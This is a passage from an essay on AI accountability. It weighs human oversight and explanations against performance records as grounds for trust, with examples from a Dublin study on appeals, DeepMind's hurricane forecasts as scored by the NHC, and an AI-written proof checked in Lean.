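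Public records seem better than individual explanations for finding patterns of error, but they would not have corrected the Lyon applicant's payment record. The two expose different mistakes, so neither can replace the other.

### Green's critique of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to supervise government algorithms. He argued that people can't do what these policies ask. People over-rely on the algorithms, override them at the wrong times, and often fail to notice when the algorithms are unfair. The policies may do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use and shifting the blame for its mistakes onto the supervisor. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight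 needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned supervision works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal and could reject it. An equivalent rule would require the Lyon bank to test whether loan officers catch the model's mistakes before relying on them to do so.

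The experiments on advice broadly support Green's diagnosis. But he draws on averages, and supervision varies a great deal with the task and how easily people can check the output. His critique is most convincing against Article 14, because a provider can comply by making supervision possible, whether or not that supervision catches errors. It is less convincing against an applicant's right to a human review. Green's remedy also has a weakness, since an agency that wants to buy a system may not test its supervisors rigorously. Somebody outside the agency would have to check the evidence.

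### When an explanation makes people less likely to appeal

Explanations can make people less inclined to contest decisions, even though the right to an explanation is supposed to help them do so. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* announced a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin in which 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants rated their trust and their intention to appeal on seven-point scales.

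| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers see this mainly as good news. People thought the process fairer when they received an explanation, and feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. The ratings give this view some support, since explanations moved people from distrust to near the neutral midpoint of 4 on a seven-point scale, and on average they still leaned towards appealing. If the court's AI is reliable, the group without an explanation may have trusted it too little.

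Two of the results suggest otherwise. A general account of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as an account of the recommendation itself (0.93), even though a general account can't tell a person whether the court made a mistake in her case. The importance of respect is a similar concern, because a polite but unfaithful explanation could also make people feel respected.

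*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a ruling, which are that it can correct errors and that it treats the losing party with dignity. The Dublin results suggest that an explanation may satisfy the wish for dignity and so lead people to expose fewer errors.

Fewer appeals can be a good or bad sign, depending on which ones are no longer filed. In an invented example, a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and explanations reduce appeals from 300 to 200.

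| | No explanation | Justified acceptance | Pacification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | 240 | 140 | 160 |
| Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| All appeals | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of appeals that should succeed | 20% | 30% | 20% |

In the second column, people drop only hopeless appeals, which saves them and the court money. In the third, 20 more people live with a wrong ruling because an explanation reassured them. The Dublin researchers measured something like the total number of appeals, which is the same in both columns. They also asked people to imagine a ruling, and someone who has lost a home or custody of a child may be much harder to reassure.

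Pacification seems the greater risk when an explanation is general, because such an explanation gives a person no way to tell a wrong ruling from a right one. There is also some reason to doubt that courts' AI tools will deserve the extra trust. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports a study in which Oisin Suttle and David Lillis found that an AI judge can be talked into a verdict, "sometimes to a striking degree". Advocates are meant to persuade human judges too, but someone who lost to a better lawyer would want to know how easily the AI can be swayed, and a general account of how it works might not include this.

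A court could test which kind of acceptance it is producing. It could give explanations in a random selection of cases, then compare the number of appeals and the share that succeed with those in the remaining cases. Fewer appeals with a higher success rate would suggest that people had dropped the weak ones. No such evidence exists yet for Britain, where the Dublin participants lived. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how people evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of what happened to anyone whose case had gone through an AI-assisted process there.

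## Performance records: checking results without understanding the system

Participants in the Dublin study learned how an imaginary court's AI worked, but not how often it was right. A record of right and wrong results is the main alternative to transparency as a basis for trust. People who defend this alternative think a person can reasonably trust a system without understanding it if somebody has checked enough of its results.

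### Reliable processes and unexplained drugs

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make this case for computer simulations. A large simulation takes too many steps for any human to check, so nobody could justifiably believe its result if that required checking every step. They avoid this conclusion by drawing on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good espresso today makes a good one tomorrow likely if it came from a reliable coffee machine, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

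They name four ways to show that a simulation is reliable without following every step:

1. Programmers verify that the software solves its equations correctly, and scientists validate the results against measurements.
2. Researchers build different models and see whether they agree. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy put its peak at almost the same time, though they differed by 5–10% on how many people would fall ill.
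3. Developers draw on the past successes and failures of the techniques they use.
4. Experts judge whether the assumptions and results are plausible, which is weak evidence by itself.

Goldman required a process to be reliable, but didn't require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek also want reasons to think that the checks work, and admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends. In practice it can end when an event outside the software, such as a storm reaching land, shows whether the software was right. A bigger difficulty for AI is that programmers have no equations of the phenomenon to verify a model against when it learned from data, so they have to rely mostly on comparing its results with the world.

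The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can rely on drugs nobody fully understands, using aspirin and lithium as examples. Afroogh and colleagues later made the same argument with paracetamol. London thinks evidence that a treatment works, ideally from randomised trials, matters more than an explanation of why it works. Plausible explanations have done harm, as when surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that theory to be false. London argued that where medicine understands causes poorly, a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate AI models is a "lethal prejudice".

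Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. An accurate model doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. But this argument is about what doctors will accept, which a good trial might change.

A harder problem is that a model can predict accurately and still be the wrong basis for a decision, as one of London's own examples shows. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care kept them alive. London points out that the prediction was right for patients who receive standard care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care. Regulators should therefore approve a model for particular tasks, as they approve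 a drug for particular conditions, after testing it against existing practice.

That seems right, but somebody has to notice the pattern first, and an accuracy score on past patients wouldn't reveal it. Testers could find it without inspecting the model's workings by entering the same patient's data with and without asthma, if they thought to try. An interpretable model would show the weight for asthma to any doctor who looked, which is an advantage over relying on the record alone.

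A performance record also applies only to conditions like those in which it was collected. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may fail in another, and London notes that patients in clinics often differ from those in trials. Similarly, a navigation app may have given good routes for five years but rarely had to route around flooded roads.

### How forecasters score a hurricane model

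Google DeepMind's hurricane model has the kind of record London wants. It learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the histories of almost 5,000 storms, whereas conventional models solve equations for the movement and heat of the air. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), told Michigan Public (2025) that models like DeepMind's find patterns "that a person could not extract on their own".

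Google DeepMind published the model's code and weights in August 2026. The model is no longer secret, but its scale still makes it hard to understand. In *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026), its developers call it an open research question how the model predicts so well from data as coarse as 28 km grid squares. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says this lack of understanding "makes us a little uncomfortable" because meteorologists like to know why an answer is right (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

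They can still find out whether it was right. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain the scoring. Every six hours during a storm, the NHC predicts its position and strength up to five days ahead. After the season, staff measure the distance between each predicted position and the storm's actual path, which they reconstruct afterwards. They compare the average error with that of a simple baseline, which uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but nothing about the present atmosphere:

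skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

In 2025, the National Hurricane Center's two-day forecasts of Atlantic storm positions missed by 53.4 nautical miles on average. Their skill was 72%, meaning their average error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, so the baseline must have missed by about 190 nautical miles. Without a baseline, a season of easy storms would make every model look more accurate than it usually is.

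In 2025, DeepMind's model was slightly better than the NHC's official track forecasts up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and better from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the official forecast is more accurate than any individual model. Readers can see that this wasn't true in 2025 because the NHC publishes its scores even when they are unflattering.

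### The model's record in 2026

The model did better still in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports Franklin's figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model predicted storms' tracks better than the NHC did, by as much as 30% at five days. It predicted their strength about as well as the NHC did, but one of the NHC's own forecasting aids did best. Preliminary figures in Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) show the model still ahead in predicting tracks in October.

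That month Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and its predicted location was the closest. The main physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least a day late. However, the NHC's official forecast predicted Isaias's strength more accurately.

Forecasts of the same storm tend to go wrong together, so these results come from fewer independent trials than there were forecasts. In 2025, the NHC issued 240 forecasts in the Atlantic for only 13 named storms. In 2026, the Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026). The 2026 record therefore provides good evidence about average tracks, mostly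 in the Pacific, but little about Atlantic hurricanes.

A good record on one task doesn't show that a system is good at another. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than simple averages from past storms. Scoring the forecasts revealed this fault without anyone having to trace it through the network. The model's developers have since added a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on that season's storms.

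### How the NHC uses the model

The NHC still makes its own forecasts and uses the model as one input. Dan Brown, its operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that in 2026 it added the model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models. Combining models helps when their errors partly cancel. If one model puts a storm 60 miles too far west and another puts it 40 miles too far east, their average is 10 miles too far west. Combining doesn't help when all the models err in the same way, so a model that works differently from the others is especially useful.

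Forecasters also examine live data from aircraft and satellites and smooth out sudden changes. Brown says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Lowry explains that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for a steadier forecast, because officials can't order an evacuation and reverse it six hours later. Average track error doesn't measure steadiness, so the model with the best score wouldn't necessarily make the best official forecast.

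Even so, a gap of up to 30% at five days suggests that the NHC gave the model too little weight at long range. This was harder to judge when the 2026 season began, because the model had only one season of results, and in the Atlantic it had beaten the NHC only up to three days ahead.

The people who score the model's forecasts are not fully independent of it. Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin and Hogsett all co-authored DeepMind's paper, and Hogsett now runs the company that analysed the Isaias forecasts. But the NHC's own forecasts were less accurate than the model's, which gave the NHC a reason not to exaggerate the model's performance. More importantly, outsiders who have the forecasts can compare them with where the storms went.

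### Proofs that a program checks

Forecasters can use a model's record on past hurricanes to judge what to expect from its next forecast. For mathematical proofs, people can do better and check the output itself. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture is about puzzles that involve colouring points joined by lines. Each line has a rule that, for any colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. Roughly, the conjecture holds that with enough colours it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

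OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In Lean, the theorem, the definitions and every step of the argument are written in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If a proof passes, people should believe it however the AI found it, even if the AI is wrong 99 times in 100.

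The guarantee depends on the kernel being sound, but the kernel is small enough for specialists to inspect, and they can run the proof through separately written checkers. Readers should also have Lean list the axioms a proof uses, because an author can add an assumption as an axiom or fill a gap in the proof with a placeholder.

People must still confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, since a small mistake can make it worthless. A puzzle is NP-hard if a fast procedure can translate every problem in a certain large class into it. Suppose someone writing the formal definition forgot to require that the procedure be fast (an invented mistake, not one in OpenAI's version). A slow procedure could then solve each problem outright and pick a ready-made puzzle with the same answer. Almost any puzzle would count as NP-hard, and Lean would correctly accept an easy proof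 of an uninteresting theorem. Lean can't detect the mistake because the file doesn't record what the author meant. Experts have to read the statement and every definition behind it, which is usually far less work than checking the whole proof.

Mathematicians who rely on Lean's check of a proof may still not understand why the theorem is true. A formal proof can run to many thousands of tiny steps, with nothing to mark which one contains the important idea. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. She could tell that only by studying the argument, since Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not what is new in it. A researcher can use the theorem by relying on the check, but needs to understand the construction to apply it to other problems.

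### When results can stand in for understanding

Storm track forecasts and formal proofs have a clear right answer, fast feedback and a checker other than the AI's developer. Forecasts can also be tested many times, which proofs don't need because Lean checks each one completely. Other uses of AI lack some of these conditions.

| Use | Clear right answer? | How soon is it known? | How many trials? | Who can check? |
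|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane track | Yes | Within five days | Hundreds of forecasts, but few storms | The NHC, and others with the forecasts |
| Proof in Lean | Yes, if the statement is right | When Lean finishes | One is enough | Anyone with the files |
| Credit score | Only for people who get a loan | After months or years | Many | The lender, or an auditor with its data |
| Emergency shutdown of a reactor | Yes | At once, in a real emergency | Very few | The operator and its regulator |
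| Asylum decision | Often disputed | Perhaps never | Many | An appeal court, which may also be wrong |

Rare disasters are difficult because even a clean record may rule out very little. If a system fails with probability p each time, it gets through n independent trials without failing with probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A common rule therefore treats 3/n as the highest plausible failure rate after a clean record. If a hurricane model had made no disastrous error in the 30 named storms that the Atlantic and eastern Pacific produced in 2026, its true rate of such errors could still be about one storm in ten. To show that a shutdown system fails less than once in a million emergencies, engineers would need about three million emergencies without a failure.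 They have to simulate emergencies and study the design instead, so they most need to understand the system when they have the least data on its performance. Durán and Formanek make a similar point about climate science, where validation data are scarce and expert knowledge matters more.

When outcomes are slow, a performance record can come too late to be useful. By the time a bank knows how well a model predicted defaults on five-year loans, it may have replaced the model. The bank also doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, but it would have to accept some losses.

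When qualified people disagree about the right answer, a score measures agreement with whoever marked the answers. An AI that matches past asylum decisions 90% of the time may have learned to judge claims well or to repeat the officials' prejudices, and the match rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Long use is not a good record either if outsiders can't check the results, as with Horizon.

### What outsiders need to see

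Trust by results still requires disclosure. To confirm a company's claims about its system, an auditor needs several things:

- Every output, recorded before the outcome was known. A company that tested 20 models and published only the best one's results would make that model look better than it is.
- The outcomes, the method of scoring and a baseline. The company should choose the method before it sees the results.
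- A log of which version produced which output. DeepMind raised the number of scenarios that its model generates for each storm from 50 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026, so scores from the earlier season don't describe quite the same system.
- The dates and sources of the training data. DeepMind tested its model on storms from 2023 and 2024, and such a test is informative only if the model had not already learned from those storms.
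- Permission to enter new cases, so that the auditor can look for patterns like the one with asthma.

For a Lean proof, the equivalent is the complete set of files, including the definitions. Users need only a short published account of how often the system was wrong and under what conditions.

A performance record may not cover a case because the conditions are new, failures are rare or the outcome will come too late. Access to the model's internals then becomes important again.
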